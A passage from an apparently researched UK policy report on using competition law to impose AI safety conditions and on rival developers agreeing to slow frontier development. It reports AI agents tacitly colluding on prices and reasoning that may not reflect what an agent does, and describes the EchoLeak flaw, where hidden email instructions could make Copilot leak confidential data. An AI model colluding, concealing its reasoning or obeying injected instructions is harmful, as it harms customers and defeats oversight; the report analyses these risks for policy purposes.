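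The position paper *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) proposes testing AI systems under competition law, though for a different danger. It argues that AI agents are prone to tacit collusion, in which rival sellers keep prices high without agreeing to, and that regulators should certify how agents behave before firms let them make market decisions. Agents built on the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 stopped colluding only after considerable effort to modify them. The paper also warns regulators against relying on an agent's written reasoning as evidence of what it is doing. The CMA could easily defend a test for collusion, since preventing collusion is one of its main jobs.

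The Lords Communications and Digital Committee called for open competition and for mandatory safety tests, but as separate measures. The CMA came closest to linking the two in 2023, when it suggested that its remedies could require firms to publish risk assessments of their algorithms and disclose information to auditors. No one has yet made a full proposal that specifies a remedy and a tester, so anyone assessing the idea has to work from the statutes and older cases.

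### Conduct requirements

A conduct requirement can serve three objectives, and "trust and transparency" looks the most useful for safety. Under it, a firm could have to tell users about known weaknesses in the model behind its assistant, who tested the model and what the testers looked for. The firm could also have to explain any change in the test results before it replaced the model. Both duties fit the types of requirement permitted by the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*.

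Section 19 of the Act gives the CMA a little more room to consider safety than the objectives suggest. Before it imposes a requirement, it must have regard to the benefits that consumers would be likely to get from it, "directly or indirectly". If a requirement already had a proper objective, the CMA could probably count safer products among its benefits, even if the benefit to consumers was indirect.

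The CMA would have to do this in public. It must consult on a proposed requirement, and its notice to the firm must state the requirement's objective, expected benefits and permitted type. A requirement that was really about biological weapons would therefore be hard to disguise, especially from the firm's lawyers.

Labels are also limited because they inform people without changing the model. Some of the most useful findings are unsuitable for a label. If a tester discovers a reliable way around a model's safeguards, publishing the method would help attackers. The CMA also has no obvious basis for sending the full findings privately to AISI, because the objective covers what users need to know.

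### Security standards for access

An interoperability remedy requires a firm to let other companies' products work with its own. Such a remedy almost always needs security rules, so it is the easiest place to put a safety condition.

The CMA has attached safety conditions to a competition remedy before, in banking. In 2017 it ordered the nine largest current account providers to build common interfaces, so that customers could let other companies see their account data or make payments for them. Companies that wanted to use the interfaces generally needed authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority, which checks their security arrangements, among other things. This helped the remedy work, because few people would give an unvetted start-up access to their bank account. The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* similarly makes the largest platforms open parts of their operating systems,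 but allows them to take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the system's integrity.

An AI version would set standards for the models and agents that a designated firm had to admit. An agent might have to ignore hostile instructions hidden in a document, keep one customer's data apart from another's, record what it did and stop when an administrator told it to. Each of these standards protects the customer who uses the agent, so the CMA could defend them as part of giving customers a real choice between suppliers.

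*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* (2026), which deals with the EU, lists safety controls, proprietary interfaces, licence terms and hardware among the things that can stop a customer from moving a model elsewhere. A safety standard modelled too closely on one firm's controls could therefore undo the remedy it was meant to protect.

The banking comparison is weaker on who does the checking. The Financial Conduct Authority has statutory powers to authorise a company, supervise it and withdraw its permission. AISI, the obvious candidate to check AI models, has none of these powers.

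### Undertakings and commitments

Companies can also offer terms themselves. These are called undertakings in merger and market cases and commitments in Competition Act cases. They become binding once the CMA accepts them.

A company is unlikely to challenge in court a safety term it offered itself, which removes much of the legal risk. Some risk remains because a rival could still complain to the tribunal, and the CMA can accept terms only to address the competition concerns it has identified.

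Merging companies have particular reason to offer concessions. As Belfield explains, their contracts often set a date after which either side may walk away, and an in-depth investigation can last beyond it. Markets for chips and cloud computing are mostly global, so one regulator's refusal can end a deal everywhere. But he also notes that regulators tend to dislike promises about future behaviour, which would include any safety undertaking, because somebody has to monitor them for years.

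Google's Privacy Sandbox is the fullest British example of a competition commitment that incorporated another regulator's concerns. In January 2020 Google announced that its Chrome browser would stop supporting third-party cookies, the small files that let advertisers follow people from one website to another. A set of new tools, the Privacy Sandbox, would replace them. The change looked good for privacy, but advertisers and publishers complained that it would leave Google, which has plenty of its own data, better able to target adverts than anyone else. The CMA opened a case in January 2021 and accepted Google's commitments in February 2022.

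Google promised not to remove the cookies until the CMA was satisfied that its competition concerns had gone. It also agreed to develop the new tools according to criteria that included their effect on privacy and on compliance with data protection principles, as well as on competition. The CMA worked with the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, and an outside monitoring trustee checked what Google did.

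In July 2024, however, Google said it would keep the cookies and ask users to choose, a decision the Information Commissioner's Office called disappointing. In April 2025 Google dropped the new prompt as well. The CMA had no change left to supervise, so in October 2025 it released Google from the commitments, including their privacy criteria, more than two years before they were due to expire.

The CMA can turn another regulator's concerns into binding terms when the conduct the CMA is investigating raises them. But those terms last only as long as the competition problem does. A developer that withdrew the product in question, or lost its market power, could ask to be released from a safety condition even if its models had become more dangerous.

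Vodafone's merger with Three, which reduced the number of British mobile networks from four to three, is a better guide to what merging developers might offer. The CMA provisionally found that the deal would raise prices for millions of customers. In December 2024 it cleared the deal after the companies agreed to upgrade their combined network over eight years, at a cost of about £11 billion. They also agreed, for three years, to cap some tariffs and to offer set terms to smaller operators that rent network capacity. The CMA and Ofcom, the communications regulator, oversee these promises.

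The CMA accepted the £11 billion building programme on competition grounds, although it looks like industrial policy. It concluded that a better network would make the merged company a stronger rival to the other two operators, and that the price caps would protect customers until then. Ofcom could help because it knows what a good mobile network is and already regulates the operators.

Suppose two frontier developers wanted to merge and undertook to spend at least a tenth of their computing power on safety research for eight years. The CMA could accept this if the research made the products better for customers, as it counted better patient care in favour of the Manchester hospitals' merger. The undertaking would be enforceable, which matters because companies may not keep voluntary pledges. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working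 on the control of very capable AI. Nobody outside the company could enforce the pledge, and in May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never received the computing power.

An undertaking would have changed that, provided that the CMA could tell what counted as safety research. It is easy to measure how much computing power a company uses, but harder to establish what the company uses it for. Work that stops a model from disobeying its instructions makes the model both safer and easier to sell, and the company would have a strong incentive to classify as much of this work as possible as safety research. The CMA relied on Ofcom to judge whether masts and coverage met the plan, and it would need someone equally qualified here.

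### A public interest ground for mergers

Ministers can intervene in mergers for reasons outside the CMA's purposes. Section 58 of the *Enterprise Act 2002* lists the public interest considerations that allow this. They currently cover the accuracy, freedom and variety of the news media, the stability of the financial system, and the country's ability to deal with public health emergencies. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *Acquisitions of businesses critical to health emergencies to be subject to control* describes these powers as very limited. But section 58 also lets ministers add to the list by order, and the order can apply to deals the CMA is already examining.

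Ministers can add a public interest ground very quickly. The *Enterprise Act 2002 (Specification of Additional Section 58 Consideration) Order 2020* added the public health ground early in the Covid-19 pandemic. The minister signed the order at 11.55 am on 22 June 2020 and laid it before Parliament at 4 pm, and it came into force the next day. Each House then had 28 days to approve it. Ministers have used the power since. Hansard's *Enterprise Act 2002 (Amendment of Section 58 Considerations) Order 2025* (2025) records the Lords motion in July 2025 on a change to the media grounds.

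An order for AI could copy the 2020 order almost word for word, perhaps adding "the need to protect the public from serious harm caused by advanced AI systems" to section 58. The 2020 order also let ministers dealing with a merger make whatever provision they considered appropriate for its purpose, including requirements "to do, or not to do, particular things". The same wording for AI would let them require a buyer to submit new models to outside testing or keep a safety team. If a cloud company planned to buy a developer and dismiss its safety researchers, a minister could approve the deal on condition that the company kept the researchers, or at least continued their work.

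Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm, the British chip designer, shows how such an intervention starts. Nvidia announced the $40 billion deal in September 2020. In April 2021 the digital secretary, Oliver Dowden, issued a public interest notice on national security grounds, which section 58 then included. The CMA had to report on competition but only summarise what others told it about national security, so it did not need expertise in defence. It found serious competition concerns. In November 2021 Dowden's successor, Nadine Dorries, ordered an in-depth investigation on both competition and national security grounds.

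Belfield recounts that Nvidia offered the European Commission commitments to keep Arm a neutral supplier to Nvidia's competitors, and the Commission rejected them as inadequate. Nvidia abandoned the deal in February 2022, with regulators in Europe, Britain and the United States all opposed or investigating. No minister had to decide what national security conditions the deal should carry, so the case shows how the procedure works but provides little evidence of how good the conditions would have been.

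National security has since moved from section 58 to the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which came fully into force in January 2022. The Act lets ministers block acquisitions or attach conditions to them, and AI is one of 17 areas in which buyers of certain businesses must notify the government first. It therefore already covers a foreign buyer that might misuse a developer's models. A safety ground would also cover harms that are not plainly about national security, such as those caused by a careless owner that released unreliable systems.

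A safety ground could also let ministers allow a merger between leading laboratories that would reduce risk in the race models but that the CMA would probably stop. In October 2008, at the height of the banking crisis, ministers added financial stability to section 58 and used it to let Lloyds TSB buy HBOS, although the Office of Fair Trading, then the competition authority, thought the merger might substantially lessen competition.

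Ministers who approve a merger in a hurry, on the word of the companies involved, can be badly wrong about the danger they are trying to avert. After ministers approved Lloyds' takeover of HBOS, HBOS's losses proved so large that Lloyds itself needed rescuing within months.

All this depends on someone acquiring at least material influence over a developer. Ministers can also intervene on public interest grounds in market investigations, which could cover every leading developer at once. The CMA would still need reasonable grounds to suspect a competition problem before starting one, so ministers could not use this power simply because they were worried about a model.

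### A condition for Microsoft's office software

The proposed designation of Microsoft offers a chance to see how one condition would fare in practice. If the CMA confirms it, one of the subjects for possible action is whether rival AI suppliers can compete on equal terms with Copilot, Microsoft's assistant. Microsoft already offers some Anthropic models alongside OpenAI's in parts of Copilot, but it chooses which ones. Suppose that the CMA decided to give customers the choice, and wanted every model to have been through AISI first. The requirement might read:

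> Microsoft must let any UK business customer use an admitted AI model from another supplier in Word, Excel, Outlook, PowerPoint and Teams, with the same functions and technical access as the models that power Copilot. A model is admitted once the AI Security Institute confirms in writing that it has evaluated that version for the security of customers' data and systems. The same rule applies to the models that power Copilot.

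The opening sentence is ordinary competition policy. It serves the "open choices" objective and prevents Microsoft from restricting interoperability or favouring its own product, which are purposes the Act permits.

The CMA could defend the evaluation rule by arguing that businesses will not try a new model on their email and files unless someone has checked it, so without the rule they would not use the choice they were given. An agreed standard would also settle in advance most arguments over the "countervailing benefits exemption", which a firm can claim when it is under investigation for breaking a conduct requirement. The firm has to convince the CMA that its conduct benefits users, that the benefits outweigh the harm to competition, and that it could not achieve them otherwise. The conduct must also be proportionate and must not eliminate effective competition. Without a standard, Microsoft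 could refuse one model after another on security grounds and argue about the exemption each time.

These reasons cover only "the security of customers' data and systems". If the CMA deleted those words, so that AISI also had to check whether a model could help somebody make a pathogen, the condition would do much more for public safety. But it would also be much harder to defend, because that check would not make an accountant who uses the model in Excel any safer.

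The rule about Copilot's own models also serves competition, because a test that only Microsoft's rivals had to take would put them at a disadvantage. The rule may also do the most for safety. According to the CMA, Microsoft's business software has around 20 million monthly users in Britain, and Copilot is becoming part of it. OpenAI's models would have to be evaluated before they reached those users, even though the CMA had never designated OpenAI.

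To be proportionate, a remedy should be effective, no more burdensome than necessary, and free of side effects out of proportion to its aim. The draft does badly on this test. If, to use invented figures, a developer replaced its model every 17 weeks and AISI needed six weeks to evaluate each version after release, customers could use the newest version in Word for 11 weeks out of 17, or about 65% of the time. AISI tests some of the largest laboratories' models before release, so those laboratories could be ready on the first day. A small British company with a model for drafting contracts probably could not, and AISI has no duty to test its model.

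The CMA would also have to explain why only AISI would be suitable. A commercial security tester could check most of what matters to an office, and any equally effective alternative with less delay would weaken the case for the draft.

The CMA would have a reasonable case that the risk is real. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot called EchoLeak. An attacker could send an employee an email with hidden instructions that could later make Copilot leak confidential information, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported that it had affected no customers.

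EchoLeak supports having a test but casts doubt on this one. The weakness lay in how Copilot combined outside messages with a company's private files. Testing the model on its own would probably have missed it, so the tester would need to examine the model working inside Outlook and Word.

The draft also requires only that AISI has evaluated the model. Even if AISI found alarming weaknesses, the model would be admitted once AISI confirmed that it had done the evaluation. Requiring a pass would mean agreeing on a pass mark, which AISI does not issue, and finding somebody to take responsibility for it.

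Enforcement against Microsoft would be strong. The CMA could fine the company up to nearly £25 billion for a breach, based on the turnover in the Microsoft decision. Once it opens a conduct investigation, it has six months to reach findings and can make interim orders during that time.

The requirement would bind only Microsoft, so it would have almost no power over the companies whose models Microsoft had to admit. If one of those companies quietly changed its model after the evaluation, the only sanction under the requirement would be to remove the model from Office, which would benefit Microsoft.

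AISI's cooperation would be equally uncertain. If the draft condition had been in force when the Trump administration stopped AISI from seeing the newest American models in 2026, it would have shut those models, including the ones behind Copilot, out of British offices. The CMA would surely have suspended the condition within days, under pressure from about a million organisations that use the software.

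A better second sentence would leave AISI out of individual decisions: *a model is admitted once a tester approved by the CMA confirms, within 20 working days, that the version in use meets a published standard for protecting customers' data and systems, and the same rule applies to the models that power Copilot.* AISI could help write the standard. This version has a decent chance of surviving a legal challenge, but as a product security rule it would do little about the dangers described in AISI's letter to the prime minister.

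If the CMA moved at the same pace as it did with Google, a requirement for Microsoft would not arrive until around October 2027.

### Objections and replies

Safety conditions could keep small companies out, because an evaluation costs a small developer a much larger share of its revenue than it costs OpenAI. In Verfassungsblog's *Compute and Antitrust* (2022), Belfield and Hua raise a similar concern about researchers' suggestion that chip companies agree on security features for AI hardware. A badly designed agreement could exclude new entrants.

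This is a good objection to a single test for everybody, but a shared test can also save money. Large customers already send their suppliers long security questionnaires. Suppose that each one costs the supplier £5,000 to answer and that an approved evaluation costs £100,000. If customers accept the evaluation instead, it pays for itself after 20 of them. A company with five customers would still lose out, so the CMA would need a lighter test for models that can see little and do little. (Someone who believes the race models might welcome a barrier that kept new laboratories out. But access to Word and Excel has little to do with how many companies can afford to train a frontier model.)

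A second worry is that incumbents would use safety as an excuse. In June 2024 Apple held back new AI features from EU customers, saying that the interoperability rules of the *Digital Markets Act* could force it to compromise users' privacy and security. Apple may have been sincere, and even right, but it also had a commercial interest in keeping its system closed, and outsiders find it very hard to tell these motives apart.

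The worked condition deals with this better than leaving the matter to argument, because an independent tester decides by a deadline, using a standard that also binds the incumbent's own product. The incumbent can still stall over the technical details. In 2004 the European Commission ordered Microsoft to give competitors the information they needed to work with its software. Microsoft did not fully comply, and in 2006 the Commission imposed a penalty of €280.5 million, calculated at €1.5 million a day, as Hua and Belfield note. The CMA would need to be ready to penalise non-compliance in the same way, but a plausible safety argument would make a company harder to fine.

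The objection about expertise is more serious, because AISI knows how to test frontier models and the CMA does not. The CMA could hire people, and the OECD, which advises governments on economic policy, suggests that competition authorities may need to begin by building technical expertise in the chips and computing systems behind AI. That would help the CMA to understand the market, but not to recognise a dangerous model. The precedents support borrowing expertise instead, since the CMA relied on the Information Commissioner's Office for privacy, Ofcom for mobile networks, and other parts of government for national security.

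All of those bodies, however, had their own legal standing when they helped. The CMA must send notice of an SMS investigation to the Financial Conduct Authority, Ofcom, the Information Commissioner, the Bank of England and its regulatory arm, but not to AISI. To be a reliable partner, AISI would need a statutory basis, a right of access to models and perhaps a duty to give the CMA an opinion when asked. Ministers promised something close to the first two in 2024 as part of the frontier AI law. The stronger version of the idea therefore depends on part of the legislation it is supposed to replace.

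The last objection has no good answer within competition law. A safety condition reaches only firms that are subject to a remedy, and whether a firm needs a remedy does not depend on how dangerous its models are. Ford and Potlog (2024), in *The Role of Competition Policy in Addressing Concerns with AI Markets*, make a related point as competition lawyers. They think rules written for established digital platforms would fit AI only by luck, and argue that designating a company is meaningless if the available remedies do not suit the harm. A developer that sells its model through its own app, acquires no other companies and dominates no market would not be bound by any of the conditions discussed here.

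The government could set conditions for some of these firms as a customer. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* recommends that public bodies use their contracts to demand audit access, exportable records, continuity plans and a workable way to leave the contract. A department buying AI tools could add safety testing to that list without finding a competition problem, though a developer that did not want the contract could still refuse.

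Conditions that apply to only some firms could also change what other firms do. If a developer needed an evaluation to be admitted to Microsoft's software but not to launch on its own website, it would have a reason to launch its riskiest new features on its website first. The CMA could not prevent this with a better-drafted condition, because the remedy would not apply to the developer.

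## The case for letting developers agree to slow down

A safety condition binds only the firm that the CMA has already found a reason to regulate, so that firm's rivals can carry on as before. Some people therefore argue that competition law would help safety most by allowing pacing agreements, in which rival frontier developers limit how fast their models become more capable until safety work catches up. The race models give this idea some support, because in Gan's calculations a common rule reduced the risk of catastrophe far more than restraint by one laboratory. But a rule that competitors write themselves may be an illegal agreement.

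### What Amodei asked for

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the July attack on Hugging Face showed what a more capable swarm of badly behaved agents might do. He proposed that each developer first give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to reach terms with authoritarian ones.

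Anthropic took the first step alone, but the second needs rivals to agree. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would require government support. In a footnote quoted by the American law firm Holland & Knight, he explained that this could mean "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions" (antitrust is the American term for competition law). According to the firm, developers might agree to limit the computing power they use for training, the design of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI.

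Lawyers have described the request in different ways. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) calls it a narrow waiver for coordinating on safety standards. Evan Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) calls it a waiver for discussing joint limits on the pace of development. Amodei's second step includes both, but competition law treats joint limits on pace much more severely than joint safety standards.

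More of the industry's leaders agreed on slowing down than on needing the law to change first. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the plan within hours, according to Miller. Musk suggested that rival laboratories test each other's models before release. However, the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thought that laboratories already had strong reasons to move at a safe pace without coordinating.

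### The White House Accord

On 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes the accord as a one-page voluntary document with four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

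The important promise for competition law is the companies' agreement to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not name a common auditor or a single testing method, so the companies may have a good deal to settle at these meetings.

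Five direct competitors and a major supplier of their chips will therefore discuss how each of them should build its products. A conversation about incidents could easily turn to release dates or spending on training. The Accord is not a law and gives the companies no immunity from the law. A president's encouragement would not protect them in Britain either, because Chapter I of the Competition Act 1998 has no exception for agreements that a foreign government merely favours.

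The CMA's 2023 guidance on agreements between competitors shows how the meetings could stay lawful. The CMA normally has no concerns about a standard if anyone affected can take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and everyone can use the standard on fair terms. The Accord is voluntary, but a group of six would struggle to meet the first condition unless it let smaller developers in. A standard that fails one condition can still be legal, but the companies would have to examine its effects on competition.

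### Sharing tests and agreeing on speed

Much of what people call safety cooperation does not need a waiver from competition law. A note published on Mondaq distinguishes exchanges about threats, vulnerabilities, incidents and defences from discussions of release timing, training investment and the pace of innovation. US agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. The same distinction works reasonably well under the UK prohibition on anticompetitive agreements.

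| What the developers do | Likely position under Chapter I |
|---|---|
| Share test methods, vulnerabilities and incident reports | Low risk, if they leave out commercial plans |
| Test each other's released models | Low risk, with limits on what each side may keep or learn |
| Write common safety standards | Usually acceptable, if the process is open and compliance is voluntary |
| Pause similar work when one developer's model fails a safety test | Uncertain, and riskier the more firmly each developer commits itself |
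| Cap training, or fix waiting periods or release dates | High risk without an exemption |

A real example of the second row is a binding contract that OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating, according to Fladgate. It would let each company look for weaknesses in the other's models and forbid it to keep the other's data. Because the tests cover only models already on sale, neither company would learn much about what the other plans to release.

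The fourth row comes from a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, which Lawfare summarises. When a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop developing similar models. Work resumes once the model meets agreed safety thresholds. The legal problems start when the developers act together on the shared warning.

A developer that warned its rivals about a dangerous ability in a model "due in March" would also be telling them its launch plans, and exchanging future plans can breach Chapter I even without an agreement to act on them. An independent body could collect the reports and pass on the technical findings without the dates.

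### Why a speed limit may breach Chapter I

Suppose three American developers agree to wait 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. The CMA would first ask whether they had an agreement. A contract would not be necessary, because Chapter I also covers looser coordination in which rivals knowingly replace competition with cooperation. A developer that decided on its own to wait 90 days would not breach Chapter I.

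Chapter I applies to agreements made abroad if they affect UK trade. An agreement to slow AI development would affect it, since British customers would get later or weaker models. To be prohibited, the agreement must also restrict competition. The Act's examples of prohibited agreements include those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development or investment", and a joint limit on AI progress fits that description closely.

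The CMA can then show either that the agreement has the effect of restricting competition or that restriction is its object, meaning that the agreement is by its nature so likely to harm competition that nobody needs to measure the effects. The developers would reply that their object was safety, but European case law from before 2021, which British courts still generally follow, is against them. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an agreement among Irish beef processors that some of them would leave the industry, to deal with overcapacity that a study for the government and the industry had identified. The court held that an agreement can have a restrictive object even if it also pursues legitimate aims.

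An agreement between developers can break competition law even if it leaves prices alone. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. That agreement covered only technical development. The carmakers had agreed to do less for the public, though, while AI developers would claim that slowing down benefits it.

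The developers' best precedent is *Wouters* (2002). The Dutch bar had forbidden its members to form partnerships with accountants, and the Court of Justice found that this rule restricted competition but allowed it as reasonably necessary for the proper practice of law. However, frontier developers lack the legal authority over their industry that the bar had over advocates, and a British court would probably hesitate to give it to them.

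Huijts, a competition lawyer at Geradin Partners, reaches a similar position under Article 101, the EU rule on which Parliament modelled Chapter I. He distinguishes safety cooperation from coordination that limits output or protects incumbents, and thinks developers could discuss common standards that did not impede newcomers.

Developers that breached competition law could be fined, and the offending terms of their agreement would be void, so a developer that kept its promise could not enforce the agreement against one that cheated. Customers could also sue. Individuals who agree to limit supply can go to prison for up to five years, but Parliament exempted arrangements that the parties publish beforehand in the prescribed way, so a slowdown agreement published this way would probably not be a crime.

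### The four conditions for exemption

Section 9 of the Competition Act exempts an agreement that meets four conditions. The parties judge for themselves whether their agreement meets them, and must prove that it does if anyone challenges it.

1. **The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress.** Slowing progress to promote it sounds odd, but more reliable and controllable models are a technical improvement. The developers would need to show what they did with the extra time. A bare delay, with no safety research attached, would probably fail.
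2. **Consumers must get a fair share of the benefit.** The usual comparison is between what the agreement costs the buyers of the product and what the same buyers gain. Users of AI would wait longer for better models, while many of the people it protected would never have bought one.
3. **The restrictions must be indispensable.** Developers would have to show that none of them could achieve the same result alone or with a milder agreement.
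4. **The parties must not be able to eliminate competition** for a substantial part of the products concerned.

Zuckerberg's argument matters most for the third condition, because no laboratory needs an agreement if each already has reason enough to be careful. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, provides some evidence. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, but Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes that Amodei wants a legal wait of 60 to 90 days. The gap suggests that Anthropic would wait several times longer if its rivals had to as well, but it could also mean that the company found it easier to propose a long wait than to observe one.

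The lack of a UK frontier AI law strengthens developers' case for agreeing to slow down. If a statute already limited the pace of development, they could hardly argue that their own limit was indispensable.

The fourth condition is the most awkward. A pacing agreement works better the more leading developers it covers, but one that covered them all would come closest to eliminating competition on model capability, which matters most to many customers. The developers could answer that they would still compete on price, reliability and products built around the model. A short-term agreement that limited only the use of AI to improve AI would be easier to defend than a general cap on capability.

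### Whether AI safety could follow the climate guidance

The CMA has already relaxed the second condition for one kind of agreement. Its *Green Agreements Guidance* of October 2023 kept the usual test for most environmental agreements, under which the benefits to consumers of the product must outweigh the harm to them. For agreements that combat climate change, the CMA said it would count the benefits to all UK consumers because of the scale of the threat, the degree of public concern and the UK's binding commitments.

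The difference could decide a pacing case. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agreement costs 20 million British users £30 each in a year, or £600 million in total, and that an AI disaster would cost Britain £500 billion, spread evenly over 68 million people. Under the climate approach, the agreement's benefits cover its cost if it reduces that year's chance of disaster by 0.12 percentage points. Under the usual approach, only the 29% of the benefit that goes to users counts, so the reduction must be about 0.41 points. If nearly everyone in Britain used the models, the two tests would give almost the same answer, and the developers would hardly need the relaxed one.

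Developers would need a believable probability under either test. The government publishes a value for a tonne of carbon dioxide, which a company can multiply by the tonnes it expects to save. Nobody has a comparable figure for the safety gained from a month's delay, and Gan's results depend heavily on the risk he assumes at the start.

AI resembles climate change in the scale of the threat, at least if one accepts the AISI letter that Burnham read to MPs, and in causing a good deal of public concern. But it lacks the same binding commitments, since the UK has a statutory target for greenhouse gases and no statutory limit on AI risk. The CMA also limited its guidance to the environment and excluded other social aims, so it would have to publish a new policy to cover AI safety.

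One procedure in the guidance would be easier to copy. The CMA invites firms to discuss a green agreement with it before they start, gives them informal advice, and does not expect to fine firms that consulted it and acted in good faith. It gave such advice to the Fairtrade Foundation in 2023 and later to the conservation charity WWF-UK. The CMA could make an equivalent offer for AI safety agreements without a new statute, but customers could still sue.

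The CMA appears to have made no public statement on safety cooperation between frontier developers since Amodei's essay. When Meta launched its Muse agent in the UK on 24 November, the CMA published a statement about consumer protection that mentioned a letter it and three other regulators had sent ministers about personal AI agents. A developer's lawyer would take the CMA's silence on cooperation as a reason for caution, since the 2023 policy on competitors still applies.

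### An order from the Secretary of State

Ministers can go further than the CMA. Schedule 3 to the Competition Act lets the Secretary of State make an order excluding an agreement, or a category of agreements, from Chapter I for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". The order can apply retrospectively.

Governments have used this power for defence, including warship maintenance in 2006, and for emergencies. In late March 2020, within days of the first Covid-19 lockdown, an order let supermarkets coordinate on matters such as stock and staff. Other orders covered health services, ferries to the Isle of Wight and the dairy industry. In 2021 ministers used the power again when Britain ran short of carbon dioxide, which the food industry needs.

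Nearly all these orders helped firms keep something available. An order allowing developers to slow down would let them hold something back, which is harder to justify to the public. Ministers could argue that AISI's warning about losing control was exceptional enough, but a developer outside the agreement might challenge that in court.

Ministers could use the power to exempt AI agreements by order, without a bill. Travers Smith's *UK Competition Reform Not A Priority For Burnham* (2026) reports that the government appears to have shelved its competition reform bill, which leaves no obvious bill to which ministers could attach an exemption. Schedule 3 also lets them exclude agreements to avoid a conflict with the UK's international obligations. Burnham's Manchester Compact might one day create such an obligation, but only if its signatories made it binding.

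A British order would not change American or European law. Holland & Knight warns that a US court could treat an agreement to slow down as a restriction of output, which is illegal whatever its motive if restriction is its only purpose. The UK and the EU published a cooperation agreement in October 2026 that lets the CMA and the European Commission align parallel cases, but Mayer Brown's *Formalising The Familiar* (2026) explains that each authority keeps full discretion. Three American developers would therefore need permission from the US government first, and a British order would mostly keep UK law from blocking their agreement once they had it.

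### The objection that it would dig a moat

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, told an audience in Washington, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," according to Mondaq. He meant that the leading companies could use both to keep competitors out.

Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that a company that accepts a costly rule gains an advantage only if the state also imposes the rule on rivals that find it harder to bear. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* predicts that new companies could not afford to comply. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse".

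In 1978 the US Supreme Court refused to accept safety as an excuse for suppressing competition. Professional engineers had a rule against bidding against each other on price, and they argued that cheap bids would produce unsafe buildings. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of antitrust experts' views, most contributors opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance. One noted that industries had often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

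Whether an agreement to slow down would entrench the leading companies depends on whom it binds. A limit that applied only above a very high level of training compute would hold back the leaders and give newcomers time to catch up. If the newcomers then raced ahead, though, the agreement would have done little for safety. Binding them as well would preserve the companies' relative positions at the time they signed.

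Two former American enforcers think existing law is enough. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, said that AI is not exempt from laws against dangerous and defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that companies "do not need to coordinate" to deliver safe products and that the law already allows legitimate collaboration on safety. He is right about testing and sharing vulnerabilities, which covers much of what developers say they want. His answer is less convincing for a joint slowdown, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that does not. The laws Khan cited mostly apply after a product reaches somebody, but the worry about AI improving itself also concerns what happens before then.

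### Terms that an exemption could carry

An exclusion order can set conditions on the agreements it covers. The 2020 order for supermarkets did not cover the sharing of information on costs or prices, and it required companies to notify the government of their agreements, which then went on a public register.

Ministers could limit an order for AI to agreements that are open to any developer on the same terms, expire after a year unless ministers renew them, and leave out prices, customers and commercial launch plans. The order could also require every party to report serious incidents to the government, publish the limits it had accepted, and give AISI access to its models before release. A developer that broke these terms would lose its protection from Competition Act fines. Unlike a competition remedy, the order could cover developers that dominate no market and have bought no other company.

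The access term would show how much the developers wanted the exemption. Fladgate reports that in September Anthropic declined to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI before release, the first time it had declined to do so for a major model. Its chief executive asked for a waiver the same month. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that laboratories have also not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. An order would have to define access precisely, including what testers may see and how soon.

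Conditions attached to an exemption would not bind a developer that preferred to race, because it could stay out of the agreement. Amodei acknowledged this in September, writing that regulation was the most effective way to set the pace because it also covered unwilling developers. In his November essay, he asks for a statute with speed limits. If Parliament or Congress set those limits, each company would have to obey them separately, and there would be no agreement between competitors to exempt from competition law.

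## What the CMA has changed at frontier AI developers so far

A statutory speed limit and an exemption for developers that want to slow down together are only proposals, but the CMA has been using its existing powers on frontier developers and their backers since December 2023. Its record is therefore a test of the claim that it can stand in for a frontier AI law.

The table lists the CMA's twelve main actions up to the start of December 2026. Only one, the June 2026 rule about publishers' content in Google's search engine, has required a company to change an AI product.

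| Date | Subject | Legal basis | Outcome | What the firm had to do | Direct effect on safety |
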